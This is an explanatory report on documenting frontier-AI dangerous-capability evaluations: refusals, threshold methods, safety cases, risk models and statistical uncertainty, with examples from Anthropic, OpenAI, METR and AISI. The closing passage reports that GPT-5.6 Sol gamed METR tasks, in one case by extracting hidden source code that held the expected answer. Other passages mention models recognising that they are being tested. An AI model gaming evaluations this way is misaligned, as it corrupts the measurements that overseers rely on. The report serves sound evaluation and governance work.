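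To show why both knowledge and compliance matter, Bowen and colleagues estimated four models' chemistry knowledge using about 400 questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then asked the same models 39 openly dangerous questions. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores of 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A report on knowledge alone would have missed this difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% for knowledge, a large gap that would not appear in a report on refusals alone. The exact compliance rates are uncertain because they come from only 39 questions, and Bowen and colleagues present them as an illustration.

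Testing a model only without safeguards is sometimes enough for the current release decision, because if the model cannot help a weapon-maker, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues give a good reason to measure refusal rates anyway, which is that they show whether the safeguards will work on a more capable successor. Testing only with safeguards is not enough, because a model that always refuses may still be highly capable, and someone may steal it or find a way past the safeguards.

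Refusals can also distort an ordinary score. Suppose five of the ransomware model's 12 failures in the first round were refusals. Its true ability could then be anywhere from 8 to 13 break-ins, a range that includes the threshold of ten. Evaluators should therefore record refusals separately from other failures. They should also not assume that removing safeguards always reveals a model's maximum ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without on two tests, perhaps because the extra training that stops a model refusing can also damage its abilities.

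### Evidence that is not a test

Developers also rely on evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks. STREAM requires them to mention important sources of such evidence but has few detailed criteria for describing them. Some of its rules for human graders and baselines also apply to this evidence, and the rest of what follows mostly extends the same reasoning.

In one of STREAM's invented examples, eight biosecurity experts set danger levels for a test over three rounds. A record of expert judgement like this should give the experts' fields, any ties to the company, the exact question and the material they saw. It should also keep their individual answers. If five of eight experts think a model is safe, writing only "the panel judged it safe" leaves out what decision-makers most need to know, which is that three did not.

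A staff survey is a natural source of evidence on whether a model can automate AI research, because the company's researchers use the model every day. The record should include the survey's wording and date, how many people received it and how many answered. If 50 of 400 employees reply and five say the model could replace a junior colleague, that is 10% of the replies, and the views of the other 350 are unknown. Respondents may also own shares in the company or want a launch to go ahead, so the record should state whether they answered anonymously.

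Usage data from an earlier model can show what people try to do with it and how well its safeguards work, but the figures depend on how much the monitoring detects. If filters catch one in five requests for malware, 50 detected requests imply about 250 in total. The record should give the period, the share of traffic monitored and the estimated miss rate.

Incidents need a more narrative record that covers what happened, which model and safeguards were involved, how the developer found out, and whether the attackers could have done the same thing without the model. A statement that there are "no known incidents" is weak evidence unless the developer also explains how it would have learned of one.

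The main thing to record about outside evaluators is what access they had. Bowen and colleagues found that METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute had mostly tested models with safeguards on, through the kind of interface customers use. A clean result from such a test doesn't show what the model could do without safeguards. The file should include the evaluators' own text as well as the company's summary. It should also note how long the evaluators had for testing, who paid them, and whether the company could change their wording, since none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised not to interfere.

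Developers sometimes test a new model lightly and infer the rest from an older model's results. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body of AI developers, calls this a relative capability assessment. The inference can work if the new model is weaker in every area than one the developer already considered safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as an older model and has the same safeguards. The record should include the older model's results and the reason for thinking the two are comparable. The Forum cautions that models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow field that matters for the threat.

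A chain of such inferences can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose the first model breaks into 6 of the 20 networks and the developer finds it safe. If the developer then clears each successor because it breaks into only one more network than the last, the fourth successor reaches ten without anyone having compared it with the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues call this ratcheting. A developer can guard against it by recording when it last tested a model in full and how much capability has changed since then.

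When a comparison with an older model is inconclusive, the Forum describes two more demanding kinds of assessment. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts believe is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation has people work through much of an attack scenario, with and without the model. The bottleneck assessment takes fewer resources, but it depends on the experts being right about what holds attackers back. Evaluators therefore need to record the experts' reasoning with the score so that later readers can tell whether a low score is still meaningful.

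### Planned tests, discarded results and contrary evidence

A developer can describe every test in its file perfectly and still mislead readers by leaving other tests out. Suppose a model is so close to the limit that each test run has a 50% chance of scoring below it. If the developer runs the test four times and keeps only the lowest score, the chance of a reassuring result rises to about 94%. This can happen without anyone lying, if the team finds the three higher scores odd and looks for reasons to distrust them.

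McCaslin and colleagues cite research on general AI benchmarks in which companies tested several variants of a model to get a good score, or compared their models with outdated results from competitors. They mention the same behaviour in safety reports only as a future possibility. There, a developer in a hurry to release a model would want a low score for dangerous capabilities rather than a high one. As a warning from another industry, they write that the pharmaceutical company Merck deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

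The first step is to write a dated list of planned tests before there are any results. If a developer plans six tests, runs four and discards the result of one, the statement "all results were below the limit" covers only half of the planned tests. The developer may have cancelled the other two because they were too expensive or because the launch came too soon, and the reason affects how worried a reader should be. STREAM gives full credit on one criterion only if the developer states whether it registered its interpretation of possible results in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

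Some results should be thrown out, for example because a simulated network crashed or a grader marked the wrong file. The record should keep the score, the fault, the name of the person who excluded the result and whether that person had already seen the score. It should also show that the team looked equally hard for faults in the reassuring results. A team that investigates only surprising successes will remove errors that make the model look dangerous and keep those that make it look safe. Following the Frontier Model Forum's advice to separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it would help.

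Public reporting formats are unlikely to capture much of this. Reuel and colleagues gave their cards no fields for pilot runs or commitments made before testing, because such decisions are rarely documented publicly. They pointed to separate registration systems instead. The developer's own file may be the only record of many of these decisions.

The same file should include evidence against the conclusion, even if it persuaded only a minority. In another of STREAM's invented examples, three of eight safety staff disagree with a "medium" risk rating, each for a different reason. One thinks the attack simulations were too short to predict what a well-funded group could do, and wants another four to six weeks. The company keeps the rating but brings forward the next evaluation and adds monitoring. If the model later proves more dangerous than the rating implied, the company can check whether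 that objection was the right one.

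## Recording how the evidence is compared with a threshold

The fictional developer's file now contains a score of 14 break-ins and a full account of how the testers obtained it. But the threshold concerns what a gang could do with the model, and the test involved no real criminals or ransom payments. Someone has to write down an argument for what break-ins on simulated networks show about what real criminals could do with the model.

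Developers can do this in five main ways, and most real determinations mix several of them.

| Method | What goes in | Rule | What comes out | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset indicator value | One test score | A score at or above the value counts as crossing the threshold | Crossed or not crossed | The value, when the developer set it, and why it stands for the threshold |
| Rule-out tests | Scores on several skills that the harm requires | Failing any one test rules the capability out | Ruled out, or no conclusion | Why each skill is indispensable, and each pass mark |
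| Expert judgement | All the evidence | No fixed rule; experts weigh the evidence | A verdict in words | Individual opinions, the observations behind them, and what would have changed them |
| Safety case | Claims, evidence and assumptions | The conclusion stands if the evidence supports the claims and the claims support the conclusion | An argument that the risk is acceptable in a stated setting | The whole argument, and attempts to refute it |
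| Risk model | An estimate for each step between the model and the harm | Combine the estimates and compare the result with a tolerance | Likelihood and severity | Each estimate, its source, and how the result changes if it is wrong |

### A preset indicator value

The fictional developer uses the simplest method, which is to count the threshold as crossed if the model breaks into ten or more networks. Anyone can apply this rule, and if the developer set it before testing, nobody can change it to suit the result. Justifying the number ten is harder. One way would be to have human teams try to break into the same 20 networks. If teams with a typical gang's skills averaged six break-ins, and teams able to run a full campaign averaged ten, there would be some basis for choosing ten.

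A preset threshold value fails when the score no longer tracks the ability it is meant to measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal with this weakness. OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a limit. They would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity but very different abilities. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published,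 because they come from its internal code.

When developers override a preset value, the record should show whether they would have done the same if the result had gone the other way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of how well a model can run a simulated influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but the use of simulated targets was known before the model took the test. If it makes a high score inconclusive, it should make a low score inconclusive too.

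### Tests that rule a capability out

A ransomware campaign requires several skills, including finding targets, breaking in and writing malware. A model that lacks one of them can't run the campaign alone. A developer can therefore test the skills separately and rule the capability out as soon as the model fails one test, which takes much less work than simulating a whole campaign.

This works only if the attacker needs each skill and has no other way to get it. A gang can buy malware, so a model that writes poor malware but excels at break-ins may supply the skill the gang lacks.

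Errors across tests also add up, making it more likely that a developer wrongly clears a dangerous model. Suppose a model has all five skills that a campaign requires, but each test has a 20% chance of missing the skill it measures because of poor elicitation or a faulty grader. If the errors are independent, the model fails at least one test 67% of the time, and the developer wrongly clears it. Adding a sixth test would increase that percentage.

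When a model passes every test for a capability, the developer can no longer rule the capability out, but it hasn't shown that the model has it either. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic reached this point with autonomous AI research and relied on a survey of its employees instead. thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for reaching it had broken down. A developer can record, before the tests, what evidence it will use if the model passes them all. Otherwise it chooses the replacement already knowing that the old method would no longer clear the model.

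### Overall expert judgement

Experts can use evidence that no score captures. When biology and chemistry specialists tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1, they found errors of scale and guessed figures for yields and doses. The model's answers also described practical obstacles as no problem until somebody challenged that claim. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This difference between users matters for a threshold about helping novices, but it would be hard to see in an average score.

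Expert judgement is hard to check or repeat, and its conclusions are often expressed in words that people understand differently. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. But one expert might use "low" for a chance of 1 in 100 and another for 1 in 10,000, and they would appear to agree. Recording a rough probability range from each expert beside the word would expose the difference.

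### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) connects them to the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

For the ransomware model, the main claim might be that releasing it with safeguards keeps the added risk of attacks within the developer's tolerance. Three claims could support this: only genuine security firms can use the full hacking ability, filters stop everyone else, and no one can steal the model. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a gang can pass the identity check by setting up a fake security firm, the main claim fails, however good the filters are. A reviewer can see this much more easily from the structure than from a long list of test results.

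The record also has to explain how the claims combine. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It supports this with four sub-claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and a well-aligned model is three times as likely as a misaligned one to pass each of two tests. If the tests are independent, passing both reduces the chance of misalignment to about 3%. If anything that fools one test also fools the other, the chance falls only to about 8%.

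Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks they should look for ways it could cause harm. Her objection applies to the other methods too, but it is particularly serious for safety cases because their writers know the conclusion before they start. A developer can partly address this by assigning someone to refute the argument and recording all of that person's objections, including the unsuccessful ones.

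In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training as well as release. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and combine training for aligned behaviour with containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

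Some of the proposals would produce better evidence for a safety case. OpenAI recommended storing transcripts of AI agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter later. It also recommended tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking further progress when this measure reaches a preset value. Such an indicator can form part of a safety case.

The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so an argument that followed them would support a decision to continue training but not to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether the measures would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be far better than current practice. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said its new requirements were slowing releases.

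### Risk models and paired indicators

A risk model breaks the path from an AI model to a harm into steps and estimates each one. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use event trees, which follow the possible consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI.

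They begin with a risk tolerance, which they would like developers to express as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead attach a probability to a scenario. Their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer then sets indicators in pairs. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well safeguards work, such as how often testers get past them. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own, which the developer sets so that the residual risk stays within the tolerance.

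In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, must reach a particular level of security against theft. The aim is to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

For the ransomware model, suppose the developer estimates that 200 gangs a year would try to use it. Without safeguards, the model would enable 10% of them to run a campaign they could not otherwise run. That makes 20 campaigns a year, and at an average loss of $5 million each, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If the developer's tolerance is $10 million a year, its safeguards must stop at least 90% of these campaigns. If a more capable model would enable 30% of the gangs to run such a campaign, the expected damage without safeguards would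 rise to $300 million a year, and the developer would have to stop about 97% of the campaigns to stay within its tolerance.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk value and the control value determine the third. Campos and colleagues note that developers currently have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so they often have to treat the safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities.

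These calculations depend heavily on good data, which aviation has. Its numerical limit on catastrophic failures applies to a defined event, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and engineers have long records of how aircraft and their parts fail. There is no comparable record of gangs using an unreleased model, so the 10% in the ransomware example would have to come largely from experts. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying them in several rounds. The experts could say which task a model would have to complete to raise a gang's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points.

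Such an answer relates a test score to effects outside the test, but it is still an estimate. If the model would really enable 25% of gangs instead of 10%, safeguards that stop 90% of campaigns leave expected damage of $25 million a year. That is two and a half times the developer's tolerance, yet its records would show that it was complying. Campos and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to quantify the link between capabilities and risks with current methods.

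### Anthropic's determinations for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, combines these methods to determine which thresholds the model has reached. Two of the thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

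Much of the reasoning about weapons depends on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, so the evidence begins with the system card Anthropic published for that model three weeks earlier. For CB-1, Anthropic had set scores it would consider notable.

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
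| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens |

Anthropic concluded that the results of these tests, together with its other evidence, supported the view that Mythos 5.1 might cross CB-1. If it had treated them as rule-out tests, the last result would have cleared the model. It explained that the DNA test's automatic grading could reject approaches that might work and accept ones that would not produce a functional virus, and it plans to retire that test.

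Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than they are. Treating Mythos 5.1 the same way is cautious, and if it is wrong, the main harm is that safeguards block some legitimate research. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. That seems reasonable, but it makes the evidence about the safeguards more important. Anthropic describes the remaining risk in this category as low but not negligible.

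A conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold needs more support, because an error could leave the public with too little protection. For CB-2, the clearest link between evidence and threshold is the 0-to-4 scale on which Anthropic's outside specialists rated the model's help. A 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare and crucial insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. CB-2 also refers to world-leading specialists, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

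Anthropic also lists four weaknesses that it thinks prevent Mythos 5.1 from replacing such people. The model has few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and a poor sense of how reliable its technical claims are, and it makes mistakes that only people with considerable expertise are likely to catch.

Another result supports the opposite conclusion. Five teams of biologists with doctorates and specialists in using language models planned how to make crops resistant to an engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease expert and three had a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, although the experts were still better at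 noticing small technical problems.

This was a small exercise about defending crops, and the plant experts may not have been world leaders. Still, Anthropic designed it to test whether such teams could match world-leading specialists, and much of the result suggests that they could come close. Anthropic's summary of the CB-2 decision lists the model's weaknesses but does not explain why they outweigh this result, so the step from the evidence to the conclusion relies on judgement.

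The version of the threshold may also matter. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that CB-2 previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, concerns replacing a handful of world-leading specialists. The success of the generalist biologists looks more worrying under the old wording than under the new one.

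Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in its tests, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying. This reasoning resembles a rule-out method, but it uses weaknesses that experts observed instead of failed tests. The executive summary does not list the remaining weaknesses or state how many would have to disappear for Anthropic to change its determination. Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards that it used for two earlier models, which limits the damage if the determination is wrong.

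Anthropic repeatedly compared new models with recent ones in making these decisions. It judged Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable in biology and chemistry than Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The new expert tests of Mythos 5.1 reduce the danger that several small increases in capability will add up to a large one, but the danger remains for later models.

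thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, raises another problem with such comparisons. Opus 5 costs half as much as the model Anthropic compared it with, and somebody should confirm that the lower price doesn't change the conclusion. Price can matter a great deal if an attacker can tell which attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, halving the price turns 20 attempts into 40 and raises the chance of at least one success from 64% to 87%.

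Anthropic gives two reasons for its conclusion about AI research. Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that Anthropic attributes to AI. It is difficult to calculate how much of a speedup to attribute to AI. Suppose progress becomes 2.4 times as fast. If the company credits a factor of 1.5 to extra staff and chips, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6, which is below the twofold limit. If it credits them with a factor of only 1.1, AI accounts for a factor of about 2.2, which is above the limit.

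The wording of this threshold could also affect the answer. Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, a doubling counts if the reasons for it plausibly include automation, which is broader than requiring that AI caused the doubling. In the example, a speed-up of 2.4 times might cross the policy's threshold even if AI accounted for a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Anthropic may intend both wordings to mean the same thing, but its staff should record which one they applied.

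Anthropic adds that outside testing produced findings consistent with its determination. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days and assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so. METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so its findings support Anthropic's overall assessment more than the specific claim about a doubling. METR drafted its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

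In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes various tests and says Google learned a lot from them, but doesn't give the results. thezvi found several similar omissions in Anthropic's much longer report on Opus 4.5. Without the results, readers can't check the comparison with the threshold. For Mythos 5.1, they can at least see that the crop exercise and the CB-2 determination are in tension.

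### Combining tests and combining risks

The result from a single group of experts can depend on how a developer combines their ratings. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert (3 on Anthropic's scale), while a third gave it 0. The average is 2 and the median is 3. Neither reaches 4, so the choice between them doesn't affect CB-2. It would matter for a threshold of 3, in which case the developer should decide how to combine the ratings before seeing them. The right choice depends on the threat. If some experts can get dangerous help from the model and others can't, a capable attacker may be more like those who can, so the highest rating deserves more attention than the average.

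Risks also add up across scenarios. If ten independent disaster scenarios each have a 1% chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10%. A developer that compares each scenario with its own limit could approve all ten without noticing the combined risk. Campos and colleagues suggest treating the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among its risks. A company that wants better coding ability could allocate more of the budget to cyberattacks, but would then have less for other risks. The record should show the division, the total and the separate results.

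### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk associated with a model, while marginal risk is the risk the model adds to a stated baseline. If the 20 gangs in the ransomware example could use a competitor's model instead, withholding this one might inconvenience legitimate users without preventing any attacks. This is a serious argument for considering marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model.

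If marginal risk is the only criterion, though, every developer's contribution can be counted as zero. Suppose five developers offer equally useful models, any one of which is enough for the gangs, and together these models enable 20 campaigns a year. If one developer withdraws, the gangs switch to another model, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds no risk. The baseline also rises with every release, so a series of small additions can take the total risk far beyond what anyone would have accepted at the start.

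For this reason, a record that relies on marginal risk should also give the absolute estimate. It should name the competing models, give the date of the comparison, and describe the competitors' safeguards as far as the developer knows them. Safeguards matter because a competitor's model might have the same hacking ability but much better filters, and gangs would gain a good deal from a new model without those filters. The developer may not know much about these safeguards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

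Anthropic uses its comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 as evidence on an absolute question, whether Opus 5.5 can replace a world-leading specialist. If Mythos 5.1 can't, a model of similar ability probably can't either. Anthropic would be making a marginal argument if it said that Opus 5.5 is acceptable because it adds little to the danger from Mythos 5.1. The same test results could support both arguments, so the record has to state which one the developer is making.

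### Before and after safeguards

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is separate from deciding whether its residual risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues would put both levels of risk in a risk register, a continually updated list of a developer's risks and the measures against them. The register would also name a person responsible for each risk and show which safeguards the developer needs at each level of capability.

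One capability determination may need to lead to several judgements of residual risk if a developer releases the same model with different safeguards to different users. For example, Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is for general use and has stricter safeguards, and as Mythos 5.1, which permits more work in biology and is available only to vetted users. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic needs evidence that people can't easily get past the filters. The judgement for Mythos 5.1 depends more on whether the right people have access and whether somebody could steal or misuse the model.

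The tests behind the two conclusions may also use different versions of the model. Anthropic ran expert testing and the automated CB-1 tests on an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals could have lowered the scores. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version. This is sensible, but readers need to know which version produced each result before they combine the results.

### The case for flexible judgement

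The DNA screening test shows why a developer might not want to commit to a fixed rule. A strict rule-out method would have cleared Mythos 5.1 of CB-1 because the model failed a test that Anthropic no longer trusts. Threats and models also change faster than policies, and developers may learn to optimise a known score without reducing the danger. Experts can notice these problems and adjust for them.

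The same freedom also lets a developer explain away an inconvenient result. A written account makes this easier to detect, though it can't prevent it. Before testing, the developer can record its default rule and the kinds of fault that would justify departing from it. Afterwards, it can explain any departure. If the ransomware developer discards a score of 14 because the simulated networks were unrealistic, it should also discard the earlier score of 8 from the same networks.

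Experts can usually name the observations that decided their judgement, even when it also draws on experience they can't fully put into words. Anthropic's list of weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 contains no numbers or formal rule, but it gave the company specific problems to look for in Opus 5.5 three weeks later. If a future model stops making those mistakes, anyone who has read the list can ask why Anthropic still places the model below the CB-2 threshold.

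## Recording uncertainty

In its first round of testing, the fictional developer recorded one doubt, that two days of testing with basic tools might not have revealed everything the model could do. The testers recorded it because they happened to notice it. Nuclear engineers work more systematically and start by sorting their doubts into types.

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain the method in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often a reactor could suffer accidents such as damage to its core. Some of the uncertainty is due to chance, since even someone who knew a pump's exact failure rate couldn't predict the day it would fail. The assessment already expresses chance as probabilities, so Drouin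 and colleagues concentrate on what the engineers don't know, which they divide into three kinds.

| Kind of uncertainty | Source | Reactor example | Ransomware example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Too little data to pin down a number | How often a standby pump fails to start | The break-in rate, estimated from 20 networks |
| Model | No agreed way to represent something | How pump seals behave after losing their cooling | Whether simulated networks resemble real firms |
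| Completeness | Something left out of the analysis | No assessment of earthquakes | No test of the filters in languages other than English |

A record should list the three separately because they need different remedies. Attacking another 200 simulated networks would give the fictional developer a much more precise estimate of the break-in rate, but wouldn't show whether the simulated networks resemble those of real firms.

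When a nuclear plant's operator wants to change something, such as how long a cooling system may be out of service, it calculates the effect on risk and compares the result with a numerical acceptance guideline. NRC staff want more justification the closer the result is to the guideline. If the result is at least about ten times lower than the guideline, a written argument that the uncertainties don't affect the decision is generally enough. Near the guideline, staff expect extra protective measures and would probably audit the assessment. If the result is clearly above the guideline, they would normally refuse the change unless it makes the plant safer overall.

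Drouin and colleagues wrote with water-cooled reactors in mind but think their principles can apply to other facilities and methods. AI developers mostly express their thresholds in words, so they can't copy the numerical comparison directly, but they can keep the same kinds of notes.

### Parameter uncertainty: too few measurements

A model that succeeds half the time in the long run can easily succeed only three times in ten attempts. A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a good choice when there are few attempts. If p is the share of attempts that succeeded and n is the number of attempts, its two ends are:

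(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Roughly 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. The 95% Wilson intervals for these success rates are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, respectively.

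These ranges overlap a good deal. If the two versions were equally capable and succeeded nine times between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. AISI had better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because that version also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. All ten attempts were on one simulated network, so the interval describes the success rate on that network, not on corporate networks in general. Pooling repeated attempts on several networks violates the independence assumption, because attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per network and r is the correlation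 between their outcomes. If the ransomware developer attacks each of its 20 networks five times and the correlation is 0.5, the 100 results contain about as much information as 33 independent ones.

If a model fails every time, the upper bound on its success rate is simpler to calculate. At a true success rate of q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper bound is the highest q for which that chance is at least 5%. This equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 13.9% for 20 attempts, so a model that fails 20 times out of 20 might still succeed about once in seven tries. At that rate, a criminal group that made another 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To get the upper bound below 1%, the developer would need 299 attempts with no successes.

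NRC staff mainly look at the mean, the average of all the values the engineers consider possible, weighted by probability. Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 NRC paper which found that the mean typically lies around the 70th to 80th percentile in these assessments, so it is already somewhat cautious. If the mean is below the guideline and only the 95th percentile comes close to it, staff still classify the result by its mean. An AI developer with ten test runs has reason to be stricter and look at the upper end of the range, especially if an error could be catastrophic.

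The mean is also easy to miscalculate when several estimates come from the same data. Suppose a malware request has to get past two filters, and the developer thinks each filter's miss rate is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average miss rate is 10%, and multiplying 10% by 10% gives a 1% chance that a request gets past both. But if the developer estimated both rates from the same test data, they are probably both low or both high. If so, the chance of getting past both filters is either 0.04% or 3.24%, which averages to 1.64%. Drouin and colleagues call this link between estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation, and they want operators to account for it wherever it matters.

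Small samples are a particular problem when a study finds no difference. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. The researchers registered their design in advance and their analysis plan before learning who was in which group.

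In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. This difference was not statistically significant. The groups were about equal in size, so it amounts to roughly four people against five, and one or two more successes in the language-model group could have reversed the order. If language models really doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time, at best. Finding it 80% of the time would have required more than 300 people in each group.

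Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more data. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. A developer could cite the trial as evidence against a fivefold uplift in such tasks, but the trial would not show that the model was below a threshold of 1.5-fold uplift. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and its interval doesn't allow for any improvement since then.

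A record containing only "no significant uplift" leaves all of this out. It should include the estimate, the interval, and the smallest uplift that would have changed the decision. A developer can show that an uplift is too small to matter only if the top of the interval is below that value.

### Model uncertainty: the wrong measurement

In NUREG-1855, "model" means the engineers' representation of the plant, and model uncertainty arises when something can be represented in several ways and none is clearly right. For each source of model uncertainty, Drouin and colleagues want the operator to understand which part of the assessment it affects, what assumption the engineers made, how that assumption changes the result, and whether it errs on the side of caution. The operator then recalculates the result with credible alternative assumptions. If an alternative would bring the risk up to the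 acceptance guideline, the original assumption is "key" and the operator has to justify the application in spite of it.

An operator can skip this comparison if it uses a consensus model, a method with a published basis that experts have reviewed and widely adopted. AI evaluators have few such methods, so they should expect to try alternatives often.

When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended heavily on one such choice, how to score attempts in which the model cheated. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

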